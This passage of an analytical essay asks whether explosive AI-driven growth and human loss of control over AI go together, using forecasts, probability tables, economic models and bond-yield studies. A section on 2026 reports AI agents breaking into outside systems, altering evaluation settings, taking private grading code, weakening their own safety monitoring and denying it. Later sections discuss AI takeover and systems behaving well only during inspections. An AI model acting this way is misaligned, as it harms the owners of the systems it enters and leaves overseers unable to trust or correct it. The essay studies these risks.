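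Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from unusual prototypes outside the areas that get most of the investment. Predecessors of the Wright brothers' aircraft and the first nuclear reactor used much of the same technology but had only a tiny fraction of the effect. He also argued that six months of profit from something like a superhuman translation service would not double world output.

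Christiano's forecast included about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He thought AI progress would very likely be abrupt if people refused to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then changed their minds.

Kokotajlo found the point about development cycles helpful but did not change his position much, and his essay already contains most of an answer to it. Even in a world with impressive AI products, an AI that only has to neutralise its opposition may need less time than an industry that has to build robots and chip factories. Faster development could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. If quick product cycles cut the time AI takes to spread from five years to two, but also brought disempowering AI forward from year 2 to year 0, people would lose control in year 1 and growth would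 accelerate in year 2.

Christiano's reply is most convincing for software, which companies can install in days. It is less convincing for the physical economy, which the highest growth rates probably depend on. So growth of 10 percent before any loss of control seems much more plausible than 30 percent.

### What happened in 2026

The output figures for 2026 show nothing close to explosive growth. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). This is fast for the United States, but it means that output rose only about 1.1 percent over the three months. Output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, an increase at the low end of the range for the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1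 percent...*, 2026).

In the same year, agents from several AI companies acted outside their limits and entered real computer systems. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face, and METR concluded that their actions seemed mainly aimed at learning how their evaluation calculated scores. OpenAI said that on July 19 five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

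In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) described four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

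Meta confirmed a similar break-in, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). OpenAI then described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

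These failures were limited and do not show that a permanent loss of control is near. The companies discovered and investigated them, and continued to operate and change their AI systems. Breaking into a company's network also falls far short of keeping power while people try to take it back. In the cases METR and Anthropic examined, the agents seem to have been pursuing a test score or an assigned task, not lasting influence.

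The incidents are some evidence that growth and loss of control depend on different capabilities. AI became good enough to break into real systems while productivity was growing at an ordinary rate. OpenAI has given its newest models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk. A forecaster who looked only at economic output would have had no reason to expect any of this in 2026.

The attack on Hugging Face counts somewhat against the idea that AI could easily neutralise its opposition, because it made OpenAI's opponents more numerous and more powerful. In November California sued the company over the attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). But these agents were not trying to win over officials, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about whether a more capable system could if it tried.

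Concealment and slow reporting are more worrying. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government heard about it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Three months could be long enough for a much more capable agent to entrench itself, even though it is a short time for an economy to transform.

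None of this settles the dispute between Kokotajlo and Christiano. Both expected smaller failures before any disaster, and Kokotajlo listed such warnings among the signs of a slow takeoff, regardless of how fast output was growing. Christiano's forecast would be undermined only if people passed the point of no return while growth was still ordinary, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows that they did.

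## How strongly the two are linked

A single year in which economic growth was ordinary and AI agents misbehaved is little evidence about whether explosive growth and loss of control tend to happen together over decades. The two may well be correlated, but even if the correlation were clear, each would need its own forecast.

### A common cause in numbers

Suppose rapid AI progress has a 30 percent chance of happening. If it happens, explosive growth has a 30 percent chance and loss of control a 20 percent chance. If it doesn't, each has a 1 percent chance. Suppose also that explosive growth and loss of control are independent within each case, so that once we know whether AI progress was rapid, learning whether growth was explosive doesn't change the probability of loss of control.

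Out of 10,000 such worlds, 3,000 have rapid progress. Of those, 900 have explosive growth, 600 have loss of control, and 180 have both. The other 7,000 worlds add 70 with explosive growth and 70 with loss of control, and on average fewer than one has both. The totals, rounded to whole worlds, are:

| | People lose control | People keep control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explosive growth** | 181 | 789 | 970 |
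| **No explosive growth** | 489 | 8,541 | 9,030 |
| **Total** | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The probability of losing control is 6.7 percent overall, 18.6 percent given explosive growth and 5.4 percent without it. Loss of control is therefore more than three times as likely if growth is explosive, but 73 percent of its total probability comes from worlds without explosive growth. Even when AI progresses rapidly, 70 percent of worlds have no explosive growth, and people lose control in a fifth of those.

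One probability can also change while the other stays the same. Suppose a new law keeps AI out of most industries and cuts the chance of explosive growth under rapid progress from 30 to 10 percent. The overall chance of explosive growth falls from 9.7 to 3.7 percent, while the chance of losing control stays at 6.7 percent. A forecaster who used growth as a proxy would wrongly conclude that the chance of losing control had fallen by more than half.

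So far, rapid AI progress has been the only link between explosive growth and loss of control. If growth also affects control directly, the chance of losing control will differ between worlds with and without a boom, even at the same pace of AI progress. The next table keeps the overall probabilities of both outcomes fixed and varies this direct link.

| Chance of losing control during a boom, compared with the average at that pace of progress | Loss of control given explosive growth | Share of loss of control without explosive growth |
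|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.3% | 87% |
| The same (the example above) | 18.6% | 73% |
| Double | 37% | 46% |
| As high as possible | 69% | 0% |

In the bottom row, people never lose control without a boom, but they still keep control in 31 percent of booms.

The top row is more surprising because growth goes with greater safety at any given pace of progress. Under rapid progress, people lose control in 10 percent of worlds with a boom and 24 percent of worlds without one. Across all worlds, however, loss of control is more common with explosive growth (9.3 percent) than without it (6.4 percent), because a boom is a sign that AI has progressed rapidly. A positive correlation therefore can't show that growth is dangerous.

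### Automated AI research

The most plausible common cause of explosive growth and loss of control is AI that does AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and that workforce builds better AI systems. They estimate that if AI matched top researchers and cost the same to run as it does today, a leading company's present computing power could run the equivalent of millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

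Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Better AI adds researchers, but new ideas also get harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if *r* is below 1, because the added researchers then can't make up for the growing difficulty. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and without other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

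Other bottlenecks are quite possible. For example, if research experiments need computing power in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not set off an explosion. A forecaster who learned that experiments do need this much computing power should lower the probabilities of both explosive growth and loss of control, which is why the two are correlated.

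But automated research would weaken human control inside AI companies first. As people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems, and a misaligned system could corrupt the development of its successors. Explosive growth would probably take longer, as Kokotajlo argues. Chan and colleagues also note that experiments, supply chains and regulation could hold back even superhuman AI.

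Automation could also speed up safety research. If it sped up safety research as much as everything else, rapid progress would still make explosive growth more likely but would add less to the chance of losing control, which would weaken the correlation.

### What forecasters expect of rapid progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of accuracy, about the future of AI. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked for the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. The median expert answered:

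| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds risk by leaving society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

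The panel's growth forecasts are much less dramatic. In the tenth wave, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2 percent a year over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent that year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Karger and colleagues' similar figure of around 4 percent came from a different sample, which included 69 economists and 52 AI experts.

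The typical expert thinks that rapid progress would make an AI catastrophe five times as likely by 2050, but would leave growth far below 20 or 30 percent. This resembles the invented example, in which most of the danger lies outside the booms, but medians from separate questions don't show which answers go together. The experts who most fear catastrophe might also expect the fastest growth.

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity also differs from loss of control. A terrorist could cause such a catastrophe with an AI that obeyed every instruction, and people could permanently lose control without anyone dying. The panel's figures could therefore be too high or too low as estimates of loss of control, and nobody can convert them into such estimates without knowing how the deaths would happen.

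Another question in the ninth wave is more relevant to control by a small group. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Some respondents thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression, none of which requires fast economic growth.

### Prosperity that hides the loss

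Growth might itself erode control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. The rest happens because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
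3. Once AI does the work, that dependence ends, and people's deliberate choices lose force too.
4. Some incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. Problems spread from one system to another. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for example, and then use the new law to become wealthier.
6. If enough of these systems drift in the same direction, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may even be unable to feed themselves.

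The second step is the most original. Workers receive about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. A government that relies on taxing wages needs healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative citizens, but it has much less reason to care what they think once it relies on taxing AI profits instead.

Competition drives the third step. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would probably lose business to those that hand more decisions to AI. Families and firms would also stop investing in skills that AI was about to replace, so people would become less able to do without AI even before it took over the work.

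Kulveit and colleagues think prosperity could hide a loss of human control. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their share of economic influence. Suppose output grows 14-fold while the amount people control only triples. They would be three times as rich but would direct about a fifth of the economy. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities, though output could still keep rising.

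*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, disputes several of the steps. It accepts that wages would disappear but argues that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to their human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. It also doubts that the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would keep competing until they lost power while truthful AI advisers warned them about it. It concludes that gradual disempowerment either requires misaligned AI or ends with a few people holding all the power. It considers the disempowerment of everyone despite aligned AI about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misalignment or extreme concentration of power.

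This is a good objection to the claim that *everyone* would lose control, but it is much less reassuring for people who own no shares in AI companies. Ownership is also a legal right that courts and governments have to enforce, and the argument's third step is a reason to doubt that they would keep enforcing it for people they no longer need.

In a discussion of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, another critic asks why politicians couldn't win elections by promising to feed people instead of serving AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors answers a similar doubt by arguing that even if every country in an arms race had a perfectly loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might only find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The author admits that it is an open question whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

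In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues on sociological grounds that scenarios of gradual loss of control include plenty of feedback that makes things worse and none that makes them better, as though people would watch themselves lose power without organising against it. Expectations alone can start a conflict, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. There is already some evidence of resistance. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and the panel's median expert gives even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU will block an AI release on safety grounds by 2030.

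Resistance is less likely when incomes are rising, though, which is why the claim about masking matters. Successful resistance would probably slow both the economy's use of AI and the loss of human influence. It would then be another common cause, making both outcomes less likely.

### Supervising a larger economy

Growth could also erode human control because the number of decisions that need checking could grow faster than people's capacity to check them. Ten years of 30 percent annual growth would multiply output by 13.8, while the number of people would stay roughly flat. If the number of decisions that need checking rises in proportion to output, and each person can check as many as before, the share that people can check falls to about 7 percent of what it was. To keep that share constant, an economy where 5 percent of workers supervise AI at the start would need 69 percent to do so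 ten years later.

The calculation is too pessimistic about routine work. A factory that makes 13.8 times as many doses of the same vaccine does not need 13.8 times as many people to approve the recipe. And an inspector who checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, whether AI made one million decisions or 13.8 million.

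Sampling decisions is a poor way to catch rare disasters. If one decision in several million would hand an AI system control of a weapons network, a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss it. A system that can recognise inspections could also behave well only during them. Supervisors would have to know in advance which decisions are dangerous, check all of those, and use AI to help with the rest. Fast growth therefore makes control hardest to maintain when it brings many new kinds of decision, as AI-driven growth probably would.

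### How growth could make people safer

There is also a serious argument that growth reduces danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with "state risk", which depends on the technology that exists at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world must pass through a stage in which dangerous technology creates a 0.2 percent yearly risk of catastrophe. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk falls to about 4.9 percent. Stopping partway would be worst, because the yearly risk would continue forever.

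Faster growth helps humanity survive only if later technology is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to be, because societies accept danger in return for income when they are poor, but as they grow richer they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In one of their simulations, leaping ten years ahead raises humanity's chance of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

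Loss of control of AI looks more like what they call transition risk, which comes from developing new technology. In that case the effect of speed depends on how yearly risk responds to it. If yearly risk is proportional to speed^ζ, and time spent on each stage is proportional to 1/speed, total risk is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1)

When ζ is 1, speed does not change the total risk. Ten experiments that each carry a 1 percent risk add up to a 9.6 percent risk whether they take one year or ten. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, and when ζ is 0.5, it cuts the total by 29 percent. This formula holds safety policy fixed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, good policy widens the range of cases in which speed lowers the total risk, partly because one safety measure can cover several experiments.

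For AI, ζ could easily be above 1. If a company releases a new generation every month instead of every year, it has less time to study each system before using it to build the next. The panel's experts also worried that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that policy is optimal, and they warn that bad policy could reverse the result. The people who decide how fast to develop AI often would not bear most of the risk. Newly rich citizens might be willing to pay a great deal for safety, but a ten-year boom could end before parliaments passed the necessary laws and hired inspectors. In the newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Growth above that rate would still add risk, and nobody has shown that 30 percent a year is below it.

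Their definition of catastrophe covers extinction and equally complete losses of human welfare. It would not count a rich population that could not change course, so growth could lower existential risk as they define it while making that kind of loss of control more likely.

### Output after AI takes over

Loss of human control could also enable explosive growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (the probability that AI leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment), Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that explosive growth requires an AI takeover. They reason that an economy needs management, politics and military command, and that if humans keep making the decisions in these areas, their slowness will hold back everything else.

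They describe the possible futures with four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that AI with good goals cannot correct them when circumstances change (p₄). Then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With invented values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of doom is 13 percent. In another 17 percent of cases, AI takes over and serves people well. In the remaining 70 percent, either transformative AI doesn't arrive or people keep control of it, and there is no growth explosion in either case. Fast growth with people still in control is impossible by assumption.

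The assumption that explosive growth requires a loss of human control is too strong. Growiec and Prettner define a takeover as AI making the most relevant decisions without people being able to interfere. Growth might require AI to make nearly all the decisions, but it doesn't require that people be unable to overrule them. Shareholders can leave a company entirely to its manager for years and still dismiss the manager. Rare interventions would hardly slow the economy. A more defensible conclusion is that people who intervened often would be at a competitive disadvantage, and that people who never intervene may lose the ability to do so without noticing.

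Growiec and Prettner are more convincing about what happens to output after a takeover. If the AI's goal is something other than human welfare, it would direct production towards that goal. Output and human consumption could then move in opposite directions, and GDP compiled by today's rules would show a boom while people consumed less. Suppose that output starts at 100, of which people consume 70. If output grows 30 percent a year while human consumption falls 20 percent a year, then after five years output is 371 and people consume 23.

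The AI might instead have goals that are nearly right. It could maximise most of what people need but leave out something essential, such as fresh water or breathable air, and cut that to the minimum because providing it uses resources. Or its goals could include something people appear to want but that would kill them, such as a new addictive drug. People might live well for years before the AI discovered the technology that made the mistake fatal.

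Output can also collapse after people lose control. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that takes over and then stops functioning, perhaps because it finds a way to satisfy its goals by tampering with its own reward. If people had forgotten how to run the economy without AI, growth would end and they would have no means of recovery. So even a forecaster who knew that people would lose control in 2040 couldn't say whether output would be higher or lower in 2045.

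### Control as a condition of growth

Businesses have their own reasons to want AI they can control, because AI raises productivity more when they can trust it. In a poll by the Kent Clark Center, the economist Franklin Allen points out that AI makes mistakes, so people have to check its results. If a task takes a person an hour, and AI does it instantly but someone needs 20 minutes to check the answer, productivity can only triple. If AI becomes reliable enough that people need to check only one answer in ten, the average task takes two minutes of human time and productivity rises 30-fold.

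Chan and colleagues report that today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people have to step in. As long as that continues, poor control limits both growth and how much power people give to AI. PwC, a consultancy, published scenarios in which AI's boost to world output falls from 15 percentage points to 8, or even 1, when trust and cooperation are low. Treasury Today reports these figures, which depend on PwC's own assumptions and are weak evidence of how large the effect is.

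If AI has to be reliably controllable before it is widely used, then people would tend to have solved much of the control problem in worlds with explosive growth. This corresponds to the top row of the table of direct links, where a boom is evidence that loss of control is less likely, once the pace of AI progress is known.

But buyers need less control over AI than humanity does. A company that uses an AI system to do its accounts can check whether they are correct and stop paying if they aren't, but it can't tell from the accounts whether the system would still accept correction if it were able to refuse. Market pressure should therefore make AI more dependable in ordinary use, which would encourage people to give it more authority. Growth probably depends strongly on everyday reliability and only weakly on the kind of control whose loss would be permanent.

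### The trade-off in Jones's model

If growth and danger do come from the same source, people have to decide how much of one to accept for the other. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, argues that the two are correlated because AI powerful enough to raise living standards enormously is also the AI most likely to threaten human existence. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years, *T*, to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by *g* and carries a risk δ of ending the world, so expected welfare is proportional to

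e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here c₀ is consumption today and u is the wellbeing people get from it. The best choice is to continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises to *g*/δ. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption.

Jones sets *g* at 10 percent and tries two made-up levels of risk. When the risk δ is 1 percent a year, *g*/δ is 10, which is above 6, so society should run the AI for a while. The length of time depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with a coefficient γ.

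| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, people value each doubling of consumption equally and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would not justify much risk. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, *g*/δ is only 5, and society should never start, whatever γ is.

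Longer lives are the main exception, because they directly offset the risk of death and lose their appeal more slowly than extra consumption does. The panel's median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, so this gain could be large.

Jones's model treats extinction as the only disaster, but a permanent loss of control might leave people alive and comfortable. If people considered that outcome half as bad as extinction, the value at stake would fall from 6 to 3, and running the AI for some time would be worthwhile even at a 2 percent yearly risk. The right decision therefore depends on what kind of loss people expect, and they can't infer that from the growth rate or the probability of losing control.

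Growth and risk also rise together in the model because society can choose only how long to run the AI. Real governments and companies can try to change one without the other, for instance by spending more on alignment. When γ is 1, cutting the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, with no change in growth, changes society's decision from never running the AI to running it for 40 years.

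## What a merged target does to forecasts

Anyone who wants to weigh growth against danger, as in Jones's model, needs a probability for each. A merged question gives only one number, and that number depends heavily on how people read the wording. In the invented example, explosive growth has a probability of 9.7 percent, loss of control 6.7 percent, and both together 1.8 percent. A question that resolves as yes if *either* happens gets

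9.7 + 6.7 − 1.8 = 14.6 percent

The overlap is subtracted because adding the first two figures counts the worlds with both outcomes twice. A question that requires *both* outcomes gets 1.8 percent, one-eighth of the figure for at least one. Loose wording hides this difference, since "Will transformative AI arrive?" could mean either outcome, both, or growth alone, depending on which definition the reader uses.

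Most people want to know which outcome to expect, and even a clear either-or question leaves that out. If the question resolves as yes in this example, there is still a 54 percent chance that people have explosive growth and have kept control. Two forecasters can also give the same answer while disagreeing about which outcome is more likely. Suppose one gives explosive growth 14 percent and loss of control 1 percent, and the other gives the reverse. If both treat the outcomes as independent, both will answer 14.9 percent.

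Some researchers use either-or definitions. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines transformative AI as technology with a large and lasting effect on living standards, "particularly through impacts on consumption or existential risk". This definition suits a study of interest rates, which should respond to both.

### Why growth and extinction both raise interest rates

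The real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation, and it depends partly on how much people want to save. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now. Someone who expects humanity to be extinct in ten years has little reason to save either. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so the rate rises. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, used this argument in January 2023 to infer what investors expected of AI. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors collectively know.)

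In simplified form, the argument is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + risk aversion × growth

Impatience is how much people prefer to consume now rather than later simply because now is sooner. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1 percent, risk aversion of 1 and no danger, raising growth in consumption per person from 2 to 30 percent would raise the real interest rate from 3 to 31 percent. In the data that Chow and colleagues used, the real rate had never gone above 5 percent.

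The next table uses risk aversion of 2.

| What investors expect | Growth per year | Chance of extinction per year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Faster growth | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Danger | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Danger and stagnation | 0% | 4% | 5% |

One more percentage point of yearly growth looks the same as two more percentage points of yearly extinction risk. But over 30 years, the extra growth would make people about a third richer, while the extra risk would add up to a 45 percent chance of extinction.

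The relative effects of expected growth and extinction risk on real interest rates are also uncertain. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) compared changes in real rates with changes in professional growth forecasts across many countries. On average, a one-point rise in expected growth was associated with a rise of about half a point in the real rate. At that ratio, one point of expected growth would look the same in real rates as half a point of extinction risk. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

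There is less evidence on extinction. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how existential risk affects interest rates, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. This supports the idea that people who expect to die soon save less, but it doesn't show that bond investors think about human extinction.

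The formula also omits any loss of control that people survive. Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as technology that makes world output grow more than 30 percent a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes extinction. They cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but their model includes only extinction. It would therefore predict the same interest rates for a rich population that could not change course as for an equally rich one that could.

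### Reading low and high rates

At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on ten-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either expected neither aligned nor unaligned AI within 30 to 50 years or were badly wrong. In their formula, expecting either kind of AI raises the rate, so a low rate can be evidence against both expectations. A high rate is much harder to interpret because either expectation could have produced it.

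The ten-year real rate had reached 2.92 percent by 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). With risk aversion of 2, the rise of 1.3 percentage points since 2022 could reflect either about 0.7 points more expected annual growth or 1.3 points more annual extinction risk.

A rise in real interest rates may not mean that investors expect either explosive growth or loss of control. In August, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real borrowing costs in the largest economies had reached their highest levels in over ten years, while governments and AI companies were selling more bonds. Fund managers quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) said the companies' bonds were competing with Treasury bonds for the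 same buyers. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres can push up rates even if most investors expect ordinary growth.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames high long-term yields on government deficits instead, because yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. One week can't settle the matter, but it also counts a little against the idea that hopes of AI-driven growth were keeping yields high, since those hopes should have faded as the shares fell, bringing yields down.

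### Bond yields around new models

Many other things move interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi looked only at the weeks around major AI releases. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released an important model. They tracked the yields on US government bonds, which are the yearly returns buyers get if they hold the bonds until they mature.

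Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, few random sets produced changes as large as the real one for bonds of five years or longer. With a 30-day window, the result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

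They also checked how each release affected forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases, and most of the fall in yields happened around those. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13, when the forecast moved later.

The formula implies the opposite, since faster AI progress should raise interest rates whether it makes investors hopeful or frightened. Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, with risk aversion of 2, implies that the average release reduced expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, reduced the yearly chance of an "extreme outcome" by 0.098 points, or did some combination of the two. Over all 30 releases, the total is about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly risk. They consider these figures surprisingly large, which is one reason they look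 for other explanations.

An extreme outcome is itself a merged target, because the model defines it as anything that makes people stop caring about their investments. That includes both human extinction ("doom") and a world in which everyone could consume without limit ("bliss"). The fall in yields could therefore mean that investors had become less hopeful about growth, less afraid of extinction or less hopeful about unlimited abundance. It could even mean that they had become more afraid of extinction. If expected growth fell by 0.1 points and the yearly chance of extinction rose by 0.102 points, the rate would still fall by 0.098 points.

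The result also depends on which models are included. Andrews and Farboodi studied only closed models, whose developers keep the parameters secret. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. When both kinds were combined, the effect was close to zero.

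The difference did not seem to come from the models' quality, their country of origin or their effect on Metaculus forecasts. Björkegren suggests that open models may let more companies invest in AI, which would increase borrowing. Investors might also expect open models to bring more growth, or more existential risk. Supporters say open models spread the benefits of AI, and opponents say nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after its release. Both sides could cite the same rise in yields as proof that investors agree with them.

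### Other reasons for yields to fall

Several explanations of the fall in yields involve neither lower growth nor less danger. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. In the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca advises caution about using bond yields to infer what markets expect of AI. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI could shift wealth to people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds would expect to earn less and so save more, even as the economy boomed.

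A similar argument is that the gains from AI go mostly to the rich, who save a larger share of what they have and so push rates down. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron say they think good news about AI improves the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer. But the cost of insuring against a US default mostly did not change around the releases, which counts against their explanation.

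Investors may also accept a lower return for tying up their money for decades. The investment firm PIMCO estimates in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that this accounts for about half of the fall in long-term yields. If so, at most about half of the fall reflects lower expected interest rates, and the simple model overstates how much investors changed their minds about growth or danger.

In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, the writer Nicholas Decker questions whether expected growth raises interest rates at all. He points out that growth brings new and better products as well as more of the old ones. If a dollar will buy something wonderful in 2040 that nobody can buy today, people have a reason to save it. Chow and colleagues accept that new products could cancel the effect of growth on interest rates, while the effect of extinction risk would remain. A rise in rates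 would then indicate only extinction risk. Economists who accept this argument and those who accept the standard formula could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same rise.

Interest rates could also rise because households compete for wealth. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that each household's share of AI labour will depend on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. The resulting competition could raise rates to between 10 and 16 percent before it arrives. Such rates would show that investors expected AI to matter enormously, but not how fast they expected the economy to grow or whether they expected to survive.

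### Prices that could separate growth from danger

Comparing two prices can sometimes reveal more than either one alone. Suppose two bonds pay out on the same day in 2046, and investors would pay $80 for one and $90 for the other if they were sure humanity would survive until then. A 10 percent chance of extinction cuts the prices to $72 and $81, but the ratio stays at 0.89. A change in the ratio must therefore come from something other than the chance of extinction.

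Andrews and Farboodi applied this test to ordinary US government bonds and bonds whose payments rise with inflation. Around AI releases, the long-dated ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to the inflation-linked ones. So a change in the probability of extreme outcomes can't be the only reason yields fell. It could still be part of the reason, and the relative price may have moved because investors expected less inflation.

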